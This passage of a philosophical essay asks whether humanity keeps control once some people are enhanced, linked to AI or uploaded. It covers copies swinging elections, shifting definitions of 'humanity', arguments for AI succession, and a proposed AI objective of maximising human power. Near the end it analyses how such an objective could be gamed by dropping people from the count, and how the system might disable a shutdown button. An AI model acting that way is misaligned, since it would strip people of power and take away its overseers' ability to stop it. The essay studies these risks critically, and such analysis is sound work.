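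Legitimacy in this sense depends on how a change comes about, just as an election's legitimacy depends on how it is run and not on who wins. Ammann gives three examples of people who come to love jazz. Daniel finds jazz dull but suspects he is missing something, so he listens for weeks and goes to concerts until he enjoys it. Elsa joins a cult that venerates jazz and uses drugs and psychological pressure to make its members love it. Finley's video app keeps recommending jazz until Finley is obsessed. Ammann thinks the main difference is self-determination. Daniel could have slowed, stopped or redirected the process at any point, but Elsa could not. Finley's case is in between. Nobody used force, but the app was designed to make money and may have exploited habits that are hard to resist.

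Ammann accepts that this standard has drawbacks. For instance, it would generally forbid pressing a button that magically made everyone peaceful. It also can't guarantee good values. A society might argue freely for a century, without manipulation, and end up indifferent to the suffering of animals. Humans would still be in control by the legitimacy test, because it doesn't require them to use that control well.

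Someone deciding whether to link to an AI system should want to be in Daniel's position. They must be able to notice and stop later changes as well as agree to the link, since Elsa may have gone to her first meetings freely. This could be difficult if the system acts before they do. *The Intercepted Self* (2025) argues that generative AI increasingly anticipates people's initiatives as well as carrying out their tasks. For example, it might suggest a film before someone has wondered what to watch.

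### Choosing a change that will alter the chooser

She also has to decide before she knows what being linked is like. The philosopher L. A. Paul illustrates this problem in *Précis of “Transformative Experience”* (2019) by imagining that Dracula offers to make you a vampire. Your friends have already become vampires and love it, but they say you can't understand the appeal until you are one. Paul calls an experience transformative if it teaches you something you could learn only by having it and changes what you care about. Her main real-life example is having a first child.

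The standard rule for rational choice is to pick the option with the highest expected value, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. In Paul's cases, the chooser doesn't know what those values are, and the experience will also change how she values things.

Even perfect information might not tell her what to do. Suppose that, by her present values, a linked life rates 5 out of 10 and an unlinked life 6. If she links, she will come to rate her life 8, and if she doesn't, she will go on rating it 6. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew would combine the judgments of a person's past, present and future selves into a weighted score, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* explains. In a simplified version with only her present and later selves, equal weights give linking 6.5 and staying unlinked 6, so she should link. If her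 present self counts for 70%, linking scores 5.9 and she should not. She would still have to decide which weights were right. (The two selves may also use the scale differently, so that an 8 from one means no more than a 6 from the other.)

A company could exploit this method by making linked customers easier to please. If she would then rate her life 10, linking would score 6.5 even with the 70% weight, although nothing she cares about today would have improved.

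She could ask people who have already linked. In *Arguing with the Vampire*, Paul and Bloom (2019) disagree about how much weight such testimony deserves. Other philosophers imagine a mystery box that has pleased everyone who looked inside, though none of them can describe it. Looking seems rational, but a box that twisted what people want would get equally good reviews. Paul suggests that Dracula's kiss may have done this to the vampires.

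Villiger (2026) argues in *AI-assisted rational decision-making* that asking an AI system would not solve the problem either. The system could predict her reaction from people like her, whose values are not hers, or from her own past choices, none of which were about being linked. A chatbot that imitated her future linked self would still be an imitation. Villiger also describes how a recommender system can improve its predictions by changing the person. If it keeps showing someone a type of film that he only half enjoys, he may grow to like it, and the prediction that he would like it becomes correct. An AI system that advised her to link might be right for the same reason.

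The philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit recommended making big decisions more gradual and easier to reverse, as couples do when they live together before marrying. Our chooser could use a removable device for a month and then go without it for a month. This is much better than starting with a permanent implant, but each step will influence the values she uses to judge later ones. She could guard against this by writing down in advance which changes would worry her and asking an unlinked friend to watch for them.

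Paul's solution is to ask whether you want to discover who you would become. That may suit a private choice, but it is a poor way for a finance minister to decide whether to link, because millions of other people would have to live with whoever she became.

### Three ways to lose a value

The table compares three changes that could each end with someone rejecting what they or their family once cared about.

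| | Grandchildren reject their grandparents' religion | An employer edits an upload | A linked person's tastes move towards the model's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consent | They did not choose their upbringing, but they can accept or reject its beliefs as adults | None, or consent that the employer engineered | She agreed to the link, but not to each change in her tastes |
| Pace | Decades, with time to argue | Possibly seconds | Months or years, in steps too small to notice |
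| Reversibility | They or their children can return to the faith | Only if the employer kept an earlier version and will restore it | She can disconnect, but may keep her new tastes and not want the old ones back |
| Who gains | Mainly the grandchildren, if anyone | The employer | Perhaps she does, and so does the company if she becomes easier to predict |

The grandparents may be heartbroken, but this is the most legitimate of the three changes. They have no right to veto what their grandchildren believe. The change would be much less legitimate if a state took the children away and taught them to despise the religion, even if the children ended up with the same beliefs.

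Editing an upload can be legitimate, even when the change is sudden. An upload might ask a technician to remove her fear of heights, try living without it for a week and give a friend the power to restore her. The employer's edit is illegitimate because the employer makes the decision, profits from it and controls the only way back. Habermas's objection to parents designing a child applies even more strongly here, because the employer overwrites aims the upload already had.

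The linked person's case is the hardest to judge, and it resembles Finley's. Perhaps nobody intended to change her. The gradual pace would give her time to object, but only if she noticed the change. The company's profit is a reason to check for manipulation but doesn't prove it, since piano teachers also profit from their pupils' love of music.

Her case looks worse when many people share it. Grandchildren who leave a religion go in different directions, and others stay, so each way of life still has people who can argue for it. If a hundred million people linked to the same model, their tastes might drift the same way at once. Each would then have fewer people around to remind them of what they used to value.

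### Why later approval is not enough

In all three cases, the person may be glad of the change. The grandson is happy to have left the church, the upload says she enjoys her work more, and the linked person finds her old tastes embarrassing. But their approval doesn't always count as evidence that the change was acceptable.

An employer who can edit an upload's desires can also make her approve of the edit. Since she would approve whether or not the edit was good for her, her approval isn't evidence that it was. The same is true of Elsa's thanks to the cult, which may be sincere. The grandson's approval is better evidence, because he was free to regret leaving and some people in his position do go back.

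Approval can fail to settle the matter even when nobody has manufactured it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses parents deciding whether to give a deaf infant a cochlear implant, which can provide a form of hearing. The child might grow up glad of her life in either the deaf or the hearing community, and unable to judge the life she didn't have. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science suggests that transformation may also take away a person's knowledge of what her earlier life was like. She may then be no better at comparing the two lives than she was before the change.

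It also matters whose permission was needed. Derek Parfit imagined a young Russian socialist who expects to inherit a fortune and fears that wealth will change him. He asks his wife to regard him as dead if he loses his ideals. Suppose someone secretly drugs him until he loses them, and the rich man he becomes is grateful. That gratitude can't supply the young man's consent, because he was the one entitled to refuse and nobody asked him.

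Still, most adults are glad someone made them learn to read, and it would be odd to ignore this. Reading helps people criticise their teachers, whereas the cult's methods made Elsa less able to criticise the cult. Later approval therefore counts for more when the change has left the person free and well equipped to reject it.

A court could check an upload's approval by restarting a copy saved before the employer's edit and asking her what she thought of her edited self. She could speak for the person whose consent the employer needed. But she would not know what it was like to be the edited upload, so she might reject a real improvement. If both versions approved, and the court was sure nobody had tampered with the saved copy, their agreement would be much better evidence than the edited upload's word alone. A court could not check a linked person this way, because there is no earlier copy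 to ask.

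## If only some people change, has humanity kept control?

Suppose the rulers of the imagined world are human by whichever membership test the reader prefers, they make their own decisions, and their values changed in ways nobody could object to. The unaltered farmer still has no say in anything beyond the town council. Louis XIV was French, but the French did not control France under him. Similarly, it isn't obvious that humanity controls the farmer's world just because its rulers are human.

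Rule by a few is much older than enhancement, and most of its faults have nothing to do with altered minds. But kings and their subjects had roughly equal abilities. Thomas Hobbes observed in 1651 that even the weakest person can kill the strongest, by a trick or with help from others, and subjects did sometimes overthrow their rulers. A peasant's clever child could also learn whatever a prince could. Altered rulers might have abilities that no education could give their subjects, and uploads could multiply by copying themselves. Joining them would require a change that many people could not have or would not want.

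### Wikler's threshold

In 2009 the philosopher Daniel Wikler asked whether much cleverer people might be entitled to restrict the rest of us for our own good. Bostrom and Savulescu outline the argument in *Human Enhancement Ethics*, their introduction to the book that contains Wikler's chapter. With some of the reasoning filled in, it goes like this:

1. People differ in intelligence, and believers in equality don't have to deny it. They claim only that all competent adults should have the same civic status.
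2. Some adults are not competent. Societies may stop people with serious cognitive impairments from voting, making certain financial decisions or even going where they like, and few people object.
3. Suppose enhancement produced a large population as far above today's average adult as that adult is above someone the law treats as incompetent.
4. If competence depends on how a person compares with others, today's average adult would be incompetent in that society.
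5. If competence instead means reaching a threshold, such as being able to manage the ordinary business of life, the threshold depends on how complicated that business is. Enhanced people could design contracts, finances and laws to suit themselves, and so raise the threshold above today's average adult.
6. On either view, the enhanced might have a duty to treat us as we now treat people we judge incompetent.

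Wikler tentatively concludes that the answer is yes, at least in some circumstances. In *Human Enhancement*, a review of the book, Streiffer (2010) calls the chapter depressing. Unenhanced people might be unable to "navigate the society that the cognitively-enhanced create for themselves", and if they insisted on running their own lives, they might put an unfair burden on everyone else. For example, every bank might have to keep offering a mortgage that an unenhanced person could understand.

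A liberal can reject step 4 by arguing that competence is the ability to understand one's own choices and their likely results. A woman who can run her own household doesn't lose that ability when a genius moves in next door. Competent people may sometimes restrict incompetent ones, but it doesn't follow that extremely competent people may restrict competent ones.

Step 5 is harder to answer, because people could be unable to cope with a society that others had made more complicated. But those others would have caused the problem. A town that replaced all its ramps with stairs could hardly justify taking charge of its wheelchair users by saying they had trouble getting around. The enhanced would owe the rest a simpler set of contracts and courts, and would probably be rich enough to provide it.

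The enhanced would also be poor judges of where to set the threshold, since a high one would give them more power. In the American South, officials used literacy tests to keep Black citizens from voting while finding ways to let white citizens through. Unaltered people might not understand a competence test's questions well enough to tell whether it was fair.

Wikler's argument is about protecting people from their own mistakes, not about making the world's large decisions. But *The Harms of Enhancement and the Conclusive Reasons View* raises a political version of it. Adults already set up democratic institutions that exclude children and that some cognitively disabled adults cannot understand. Beings capable of much more sophisticated cooperation might claim a similar right to set up institutions too complex for us. They wouldn't need to take away anyone's vote, because the old elections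 could continue after the important decisions had moved to the new institutions.

One weakness of the comparison with children is that children grow up. Nearly every voter was once too young to vote, whereas an unaltered person would be excluded for life. The philosopher Robert Sparrow (2015), in *Enhancement and Obsolescence*, notes that today's differences between age groups are mostly matters of degree that education can reduce. Enhanced people might have abilities that others lack entirely and can never acquire, so schooling might not help.

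### Could altered people matter more?

The philosopher Allen Buchanan doubts that enhancement could raise someone's moral status, making their interests count for more than ours, even if it could raise their intelligence without limit. He argues that all persons have the same moral status because personhood is a threshold, like legal adulthood. A woman of ninety is no more an adult than a woman of thirty. Superior beings might likewise be more admirable than us, but they would not be persons to a higher degree. Buchanan favours a version of this view that goes back to Kant, in which the threshold is the capacity to be accountable for reasons.

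Agar disagrees in *Why is it possible to enhance moral status*. He argues that "post-persons", beings with a higher moral status than ordinary persons, are possible, and that we should avoid anything that risks creating them. Many people think researchers may kill mice, but not humans, to cure a human disease. If post-persons' moral status were as far above ours as ours is above that of mice, they might be entitled to sacrifice us when their needs were great enough.

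Buchanan's side can object that nobody has convincingly described what ability the higher threshold would require. Agar's side can reply that a mouse couldn't describe the threshold it falls below either. That reply is a fair warning against overconfidence, but it gives no reason to think a higher threshold exists.

Even if Buchanan is right, equal status may protect people less than it seems to. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) describes "super-beneficiaries", beings that get far more well-being than humans from the same resources. Suppose the energy that supports one human for a month could run ten digital minds for a year. Giving it to the digital minds would provide 120 months of life instead of one, so an official who counted everyone's interests equally would have a strong reason to do so.

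Equal status doesn't bring equal power either. A tourist matters as much as a citizen but cannot vote in the country's elections. Buchanan's view would give the farmer a strong objection to being sacrificed, but she would need a further argument to regain her say in major decisions.

### Yesterday's child

Enhanced people might not keep control for long. In *Yesterday's Child* (2019), Sparrow observes that anyone who expects gene editing to enhance people soon must be assuming rapid progress. That progress would soon make each group of enhanced children out of date. Children conceived in 2035 would have better enhancements than those conceived in 2030, and those conceived in 2040 better still. Since the editing has to happen in the embryo, the earlier groups couldn't update their genes later.

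In an earlier paper, Sparrow describes how this would affect people's careers. People now spend perhaps 20 or 30 years at the peak of their abilities relative to others. If enhancements improved as fast as consumer electronics, that peak might last two or three years, in a person's early twenties. After that, younger people would always be better suited to positions of power. Longer life is one of the enhancements people most want, but it would add to the years they spend out of date.

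Brain implants might still leave some people behind. The brain may adapt fully to some implants only in early childhood, and surgery to fit one may leave scar tissue that rules out a better one later. A government could promise everyone the latest enhancements, but it would have to pay to update the whole population every few years.

In such a society, a minister of 24 might be unable to follow the government's work by 35. Enhanced people would still rule as a group, but most of them would spend most of their lives under rulers cleverer than themselves. Sparrow suggests that the year people were enhanced would divide them into new classes, and that people might find it harder to keep believing in equality.

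Savulescu replies in *Rational Freedom and Six Mistakes of a Bioconservative* that all this depends on speculation about how fast gene editing will advance. Sparrow accepts that slow progress would be much less troubling, because people already get used to younger generations overtaking them. In *Embracing Human Obsolescence*, Danaher agrees that rapid obsolescence is a problem but doesn't think it settles whether enhancement is worth having.

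Progress will probably be slower with genes than with phones. If designers released a new set of edits every five years and needed 20 years to see how the resulting adults turned out, they would be releasing the fifth set by the time they could judge the first. Sparrow himself mentions this delay as a practical obstacle.

Sparrow may also overestimate how much power depends on ability. Presidents and judges in their seventies often hold power over people who think faster than they do, because they have experience, money and allies. Enhanced people whose enhancements are out of date might use the same advantages to stay in office. That would slow the turnover of rulers, but it wouldn't help unaltered people, who would have neither the newest abilities nor positions of power.

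### A million votes

Uploads who can vote could gain power much faster than any new generation of children, because they can copy themselves. Suppose 40 million people are voting in an election, and a candidate is about to lose by two percentage points, or 800,000 votes. On the morning of the election, a rich supporter who has uploaded makes a million copies of herself, and they all vote for the candidate, who wins. If each copy costs $5 to run for the day, she spends $5 million.

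Nobody has bribed or deceived these voters. Each copy is as human as the original and votes for the candidate she sincerely prefers. But one person's opinion has outweighed the opinions of 800,000 others because she could pay for the computers. Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, conclude that once people can mass-produce minds that reliably support any cause, society must either change the rule of one person, one vote or regulate the creation of minds.

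Limiting how many copies uploads can make of themselves need not be prejudice against them. Shulman and Bostrom suggest asking whether we would accept the same rule for ordinary humans with the same powers. If people could have a baby every few minutes by pouring garden waste into a machine, governments would surely limit how many they had.

One remedy is to make anyone who copies herself share her vote with the copies. Each of the million would then have about a millionth of a vote, so copying herself would gain her no votes. This seems fair on the day the copies start running. Thirty years later, one may be a nurse and another a monk, and they may disagree about everything, but each would still have almost no vote. The law could give copies full votes after 18 years, as many countries do with children, but anyone making copies to win elections would only have to wait. If the law counted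 time as the copies experienced it, those running a hundred times faster than a brain would get full votes in about 66 days.

Governments could instead limit copying. Shulman and Bostrom mention quotas and bonds, which would require people to set aside enough money to support each copy before making it. A bond would protect copies from poverty, but it wouldn't stop a rich person from making enough copies to win an election. A strict quota would, if the government could enforce it. Bostrom and Shulman accept that enforcement would mean monitoring privately owned computers, perhaps with digital inspectors that keep no memories, like those Shulman proposed for enforcing treaties.

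Some people would still make copies illegally. Those copies would have done nothing wrong, but giving them full votes would reward whoever made them. Bostrom and Shulman would allow limits on these copies' political power to remove that incentive. Each copy would then have less say than a similar person because of someone else's crime.

A third remedy is to give humans special privileges over digital minds. Since the uploads are assumed to be human, these privileges would have to be reserved for people with biological bodies. Defenders could argue that communities may favour their own members, as states favour their citizens, or that biological people would be entitled to a large share of resources while they had more bargaining power. Shulman and Bostrom warn that people have used similar arguments to justify racial oppression. They add that favouring one's own community wouldn't justify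 excluding digital minds that already worked in it as advisers or administrators. The argument from bargaining power would also fail once biological people became weak enough to need protection.

Finally, people could create digital minds that wanted to protect everyone else's rights. If most of the population were contented minds like these, the rights might survive even after biological people were a tiny minority. Shulman and Bostrom ask whether it would be wrong to design minds to consent to this arrangement, and compare it with editing the genes of future children to give them particular attitudes. Creating such minds would also mean mass-producing voters who reliably supported a cause, which the other remedies are meant to prevent. Even if the cause were good, the designers could have chosen a different one.

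Making copies of an upload share a vote looks like the best protection against someone suddenly buying an election. It would do much less to limit the influence of uploads whose numbers grew slowly and lawfully. If uploads eventually outnumbered unaltered people by 99 to 1, and most had lived separate lives long enough to deserve full votes, they would win every election fairly. Unaltered people would then have to depend on the majority to act on their behalf.

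### When some people can act for everyone

Britain's House of Commons has only 650 members, but other people in Britain also have political power because they elect the members and can replace them. Members can act for their voters even when they know more and disagree with them. In 1774 Edmund Burke told the voters of Bristol that he owed them his judgment and would not simply follow their opinions. Six years later he gave up the seat because he was going to lose it.

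A court-appointed guardian also acts for another person. If a man has advanced dementia, his guardian may pay his bills and decide where he lives. She may serve him better than any politician serves a voter, but he doesn't control his affairs through her, because he can't dismiss her. A judge can, which protects him if she steals his money. People under altered rulers might lack even this protection, because any judge who could follow the rulers' reasoning might have to be altered too.

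The rulers of the imagined world began more like a parliament, because the unaltered people chose to let them make the major decisions. But the grandchildren of those people made no such choice. And if nobody can take the power back, the original choice was closer to giving it away than delegating it.

Unaltered people could keep the ability to remove their rulers without understanding everything the rulers did. Patients leave bad doctors without studying medicine, and voters dismiss governments when prices rise. This works when results appear quickly and are easy to judge, but works badly for a treaty whose faults may take 50 years to appear, or for a reckless threat that happens not to start a war. Rival altered politicians could expose each other's mistakes, but they would have little reason to explain them to unaltered voters if those voters made up 1% of the electorate.

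A second chamber, elected only by unaltered people and able to dismiss the government, would give those voters influence however few they were. But if only 1% of the population were unaltered, it would also let them overrule the other 99%, who are human too. The chamber would be easier to justify if it could act only when a decision threatened unaltered people's rights or could not be reversed.

Perhaps the rulers could act for everyone if anyone were free to become one of them. Bostrom and Shulman propose offering everyone "posthuman" paths of development. This would prevent the rulers from becoming a closed caste and give the farmer a way to gain power without their permission.

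But not everyone could be enhanced. Adults are too old for embryo editing, and others might not be able to pay. According to Streiffer, the philosopher Peter Singer suggested that governments could provide genetic enhancement for people at the bottom of society and restrict it for those at the top. Streiffer thinks it is naive to expect this in today's politics.

Some people would refuse enhancement or uploading even if it were free, for example because they believe that uploading is death. Bognar (2025), in *Liberalism and Human Genetic Enhancement*, describes how an enhanced elite and an unenhanced underclass could develop even in a decent liberal democracy, partly through social distrust and people's resistance to knowledge. A government could therefore offer everyone the same treatment and still end up with a divided society.

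An open route to office can also demand too much. From 1673, English law required people in public office to take communion in the Church of England. A Catholic could qualify by taking it, but he would have to give up part of the faith that made him want Catholics in office. The farmer would face a similar difficulty if she had to upload before she could represent people who had chosen not to.

The more power altered people gained, the more pressure others would face to join them. Sparrow calls this a collective action problem, in which each person has good reason to enhance once others can, although everyone might prefer that nobody could. *Human Enhancement Ethics* uses height as an example. If everyone grew six inches taller, nobody would gain an advantage, but people would need more food and bigger vehicles. Greater intelligence is useful in itself as well as in competition, so people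 might gain something even if everyone had it, but they could still feel forced to accept a change they didn't want.

Sparrow suggests banning enhancements that people cannot update. But Singer, in the same book as Wikler, points out that couples could go abroad to get them, and that a country with a ban might fall behind its competitors. A ban that stopped only poorer people from enhancing would make the division worse.

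People who upload because they would otherwise lose their say have not freely approved of being ruled by uploads. Open access to uploading is better evidence of approval when those who decline it keep enough power to remove the rulers. The uploads can act for the farmer who never uploads if she can help vote them out, but they are at best her guardians if uploading is her only way to get a say.

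## Can widening the word "humanity" hide a loss of control?

The government of the farmer's world could try to reassure her by announcing that humans hold 85% of the power. It could announce 10% or 100% just as truthfully by changing whom it counted as human.

### One world, six answers

Suppose we could measure each group's influence over large decisions. In this invented example, eight billion unaltered people have 10% of the influence, enhanced people 20%, linked people 25%, uploads copied from 1,000 originals 30%, and AI systems 15%.

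| Who counts as human | Human control | Human control if linked people get credit for only a fifth of their influence |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered people only | 10% | 10% |
| All living members of the species | 55% | 35% |
| The species and uploads | 85% | 65% |
| The species, uploads and AI systems that are moral agents | 100% | 100% |

The last column assumes that only a fifth of linked people's influence depends on their own judgement, so 5 of their 25 points are theirs and the other 20 belong to the AI systems they think through. This turns the majority in the second row into a minority. Living members of the species keep more than half of the influence only if more than 80% of linked people's influence depends on their own judgement. The bottom row doesn't change, because its count includes AI systems and so can't show that they are doing linked people's thinking.

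The cells all describe the same world and differ only in who counts as human. But changing the definition over time can hide a change in who holds power. Suppose a statistics office began publishing humanity's share of power when unaltered people held all of it. If it widened its definition whenever a new kind of ruler appeared, it would report 100% every year, even as the unaltered share fell to 10%. The office could avoid this by keeping one definition, or by publishing the five shares separately so that readers could add up the ones they care about.

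Even an agreed total says nothing about how the power is spread. Each of the 1,000 originals has, through their copies, about 24 million times the influence of an average unaltered person. (Real influence doesn't add up as neatly as this, either. If three parties have 49, 49 and 2 seats and a majority passes laws, any two can pass one, so the party with 2 seats has as much voting power as the others.)

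### What goes wrong at each end

The widest count follows Ord's test and has the same weakness. Under both, a takeover by AI systems that are moral agents would not count as a loss of human control. If these systems' share of influence rose from 15% to 100%, the widest count would still put human control at 100%.

The narrowest count, which includes only unenhanced people, has the opposite problem: it can show a loss of control where there was none. Suppose a safe treatment greatly improves memory and reasoning, and all eight billion people choose to take it. The next day they have the same families, jobs, laws and officeholders, but human control by this count has fallen from 100% to zero. A treaty that protected human control in this sense would have to ban the treatment, and a government that wanted obedient citizens could cite the treaty to justify keeping them less capable.

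### People who would accept the wide end

Some writers would not mind if AI systems replaced us. The philosopher Derek Shiller defended artificial replacement in a 2017 paper, which the philosopher Émile Torres quotes in Truthdig's *Team Human vs. Team Posthuman*. With the connecting steps filled in, the argument is roughly this:

1. People will probably soon be able to create artificial beings with whatever physical and mental traits they choose.
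2. Those beings could have better lives than ours.
3. The planet's resources are limited, and whatever we use is unavailable to them.
4. So we should "engineer our extinction" and leave the resources to them.

Getting from step 3 to step 4 requires a demanding moral theory, such as the supposed duty to create posthuman successors, which Rueda rejects. The gain from getting rid of unaltered people could also be small. If they could live well on 1% of the resources, the artificial beings would have only about 1% more without them.

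Matthew Barnett, an AI researcher who co-founded the start-up Mechanize, expects humanity to lose power even if advanced AI arrives peacefully and under strict regulation, but doesn't think this has to be bad. Barnett argues that it looks bad to people who feel loyal to the species, but that from a cosmopolitan point of view, sophisticated AI agents may deserve a share of the future just as our children do. Barnett compares us to eighteenth-century aristocrats, who might have kept their dominance for a few more decades by obstructing the industrial revolution. But they were individuals with different interests, and many prospered from industry, some by becoming industrialists. Over time, they came to care more about other people's prospects than about their class's supremacy.

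The comparison shows that a group can lose power without its members being worse off. But the aristocrats' grandchildren could vote, study and do business on equal terms with everyone else's, and they lived under laws that the new rulers also needed. Unaltered people might never be equal to AI systems in these ways unless they uploaded, as Barnett suggests. The argument also assumes that AI agents have interests, unlike the workers in Bostrom's society, where nothing is conscious.

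Others present succession to AI as destiny. Torres quotes the computer scientist Richard Sutton, who calls it "inevitable" and says we should not resist it. Google's co-founder Larry Page has called digital life the natural and desirable next step in cosmic evolution. The AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber finds grandeur in being a small part of a universe that is growing more complex. None of this shows that we should step aside. Even if succession is inevitable, we could have reason to resist it, just as people see doctors although they will eventually die.

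### Does humanity end if it has successors?

Torres objects to all of this and distinguishes two meanings of "human extinction". It can mean that our species disappears, or that it disappears without leaving successors. (In other work Torres calls these terminal and final extinction.) If intelligent machines replaced us next century, only the first would have happened.

Torres argues in Truthdig that confusion over the word "humanity" suits transhumanists, who want to use technology to transform people, and longtermists, who give great weight to the distant future. Many of them say that preventing human extinction is a top priority, and the public takes this to mean protecting *Homo sapiens*. But if "humanity" includes our posthuman descendants, our species could disappear without that counting as human extinction. Elon Musk has described a battle between "extinctionists" and "humanists"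 and evidently sides with the humanists, yet his company Neuralink is trying to connect brains to AI. Torres thinks Musk is worried about what will replace us, not about whether we will be replaced.

The distinction also applies to power. Unaltered people alone might lose control, or everyone who came from humanity might. In the numerical example, unaltered people have lost control, while enhanced people, linked people and uploads together still have 75% of the influence. A politician who says "humanity is still in control" may mean only that this wider group has control, but the farmer may take it to mean that unaltered people do.

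Torres makes the charge of deception too broadly. Toby Ord states his wide definition openly in *The Precipice*, and in the passages Torres quotes, he writes that we may have to change to fulfil our potential, not that anyone should get rid of people who decline to. Torres predicts that posthumans would marginalise or eliminate those people, but Ord doesn't recommend it. Torres also defines a real humanist as someone who opposes any posthuman being replacing or marginalising our species for centuries or millennia. This definition has the same problem as the narrowest count if everyone freely chooses to change. Torres is still right that there is confusion, whether or not anyone intends it.

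### "No loss" and "a loss worth accepting"

Someone defending the farmer's world could deny that it is a case of disempowerment, or admit that it is and argue that the results justify it. These claims need different support. If a town demolishes fifty houses to build a hospital, the mayor can argue that the hospital is worth it and compensate the owners. The mayor could also redefine "house" to include hospital beds and report that the town has more houses than ever. The town would then never debate whether the hospital was worth it, and nobody would owe the owners anything.

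Shiller calls the outcome extinction and Barnett calls it disempowerment, so readers can see what they are being asked to accept and can refuse. This makes the most radical defenders of succession clearer than people who reach a similar future by widening the definition of humanity. Torres's account of effective accelerationism, a movement that wants AI development to go as fast as possible, shows how a position can become unclear. One issue of the movement's newsletter lists human flourishing among the movement's core values, while another describes the ideology as not human-centric, because any flourishing consciousness is good.

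One can also reasonably defend the claim of "no loss" with facts instead of a definition. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that handing decisions to AI systems could increase "our effective control" if the systems were aligned, meaning that they reliably pursued what people wanted. People are often selfish and incompetent, and letting them make every decision might be like leaving important choices to a ten-year-old. On this view, the AI systems' 15% in the example could count towards human control without anyone calling them human, much as an army's power counts as its government's.

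That claim is better than a definition because evidence could show it to be false. But the essay switches between decisions that are good for people and decisions that people would have wanted. An AI system that gave everyone an excellent life regardless of what they asked for would be a benevolent ruler, and people would not control it. The claim holds only if the system would act differently when people wanted something different.

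The essay also argues that AI systems that did what people wanted would be unlikely to leave everyone powerless. Truthful AI advisers would warn the leaders of the dominant states and AI companies of the danger, and these leaders would be few enough to coordinate. The essay therefore estimates that extreme concentration of power is about ten times more likely than every human losing power after the technical problem of alignment has been solved. If that is right, a high figure for human control would be compatible with nearly everyone having no control.

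In the essay's most pessimistic scenario, people come to believe in AI rights and AI succession because those beliefs justify what already profits them. Companies that give their AI systems more freedom do better, so their owners decide that the systems deserve it. The owners don't feel entitled to judge even an AI system whose goal is to make paperclips. People could widen the meaning of "humanity" for the same reason. That wouldn't make the wider meaning wrong, but people should be suspicious of a definition that becomes popular just when adopting it becomes profitable.

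### Telling an AI system to maximise human power

Engineers who want to prevent disempowerment might give an AI system the goal of increasing human power. In *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, Heitzig and Potham (2025) proposed a version of this goal and tested it on a robot in a small simulated world where a locked door blocked a person's way. Nobody told the robot where the person wanted to go. In all five training runs, it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move aside, because this gave the person more places to reach.

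Their measure covers everything a person might want, not only what she wants now. For each possible goal, the AI system estimates the chance *c* that she would achieve it if she had it. Her power, in bits, is

log₂(c₁² + c₂² + c₃² + …)

By this measure, someone who can choose freely between two outcomes has 1 bit of power, and someone who can choose among eight has 3 bits. If the outcome is the same whatever she wants, she has 0 bits. A linked person who merely approves what an AI system has already decided therefore has 0 bits.

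To combine people, Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, derive a formula from a list of conditions, such as a preference for equality. With the setting for inequality at 1, the score at any moment is

−log₂(2^(−first person's power) + 2^(−second person's power) + …)

An AI system could try to raise this score by helping people, but also by altering them, multiplying them or changing who counts.

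Altering people can raise their measured power. Heitzig and Potham assume that people sometimes choose the wrong option, especially from a long menu. If β measures how reliably someone picks what she wants, the best menu for her has about e^β − 1 options. Raising β from 2 to 3 increases the best menu from about 6 options to 19, and her power from about 1.1 bits to 2.4. The 2025 paper points out that the AI system therefore has an incentive to bring about situations in which people are more rational. It could do this by teaching them, but a drug or an implant that raised β by the same amount would score just as well under the formula.

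The system would gain nothing by changing what people want, since the score does not depend on their actual goals. This is an advantage over a system designed to satisfy people's desires, which could succeed by making them want less. But the score also would not fall if an enhancement erased everything a woman cared about and left her options intact.

Whether **multiplying people** raises the score depends on how the system combines their power. If it simply added everyone's bits together, a million copies of an upload with 10 bits each would add 10 million bits, and the system would have an incentive to make more. Heitzig and Potham's formula removes this incentive. One person with 3 bits gives a score of 3, and adding an identical copy lowers the score to 2. Adding even a person with unlimited power would not change the score, so making extra people never raises it.

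**Changing who counts** is the most dangerous of the three. Suppose the farmer has no bits and an upload has 10. Together they score just below 0, because the formula gives most weight to the weakest person. If the system stops counting the farmer as human, the score rises to 10. Killing her would not raise the score this way if the dead stayed on the list, since she would still count as someone without power. The formula takes the list of humans as given, so the score depends on who keeps the list. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that in very large settings "the identification of who counts as human" is likely to become an issue.

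The formula also protects the weak less than its penalty on inequality suggests. Suppose three people have 1 bit each, which gives a score of about −0.6. If the system takes away the farmer's last choice and gives the other two enormous power, the score rises to almost 0. A higher inequality setting would prevent this. The setting would have to be about 33 to ensure that no gain to eight billion other people could outweigh one person's last choice between two options.

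Such a system might also refuse to let people get rid of it. Heitzig and Potham expect it to accept a pause button in most cases but to disable a button that would destroy it, because people would permanently lose its help. The power to end its influence would then be one of the few powers it had a reason to withhold from people.

### What laws and declarations mean by "human"

Lawmakers have mostly written about humans without thinking of uploads. The *Born-Alive Infants Protection Act of 2002* added a definition to the U.S. Code under the heading *"Person", "human being", "child", and "individual" as including born-alive infant*. In federal laws and regulations, these words "shall include" every infant of the species *Homo sapiens* who is born alive. A genetically enhanced baby qualifies as long as she belongs to the species, and nothing suggests that she would lose her status by linking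 to an AI system as an adult. The definition leaves the legal position before birth unchanged, so it doesn't settle whether an edited embryo has any legal status. It also doesn't settle whether uploads count, because they aren't born but the word "include" doesn't limit the definition to those who are.

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires designers to build high-risk AI systems that "natural persons" can oversee effectively. Lawyers use that phrase for human beings as opposed to companies, and the Act does not define it. Enhanced and linked people would presumably qualify. The article also requires that overseers be able to stay aware of people's tendency to rely too much on a system's output, which would be difficult for someone who used the system she was overseeing to think. An upload might instead fit the Act's broad definition of an AI system, which covers machine-based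 systems that work out from their inputs how to produce outputs such as decisions. The upload would then be something for natural persons to oversee.

*Can AI be conscious in Ohio* counts twelve American states where legislators have introduced bills that declare AI systems non-conscious, deny them legal personhood or make related provisions. Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee have passed theirs. Tennessee's bill excludes AI systems from the legal meanings of "human being", "life" and "natural person", according to AI Law Wiki's *State AI Legislation Week April 24 2026* (2026). Oklahoma's House of Representatives approved a bill by 94 votes to 2. The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) reports that vote and criticises such laws as premature and too categorical.

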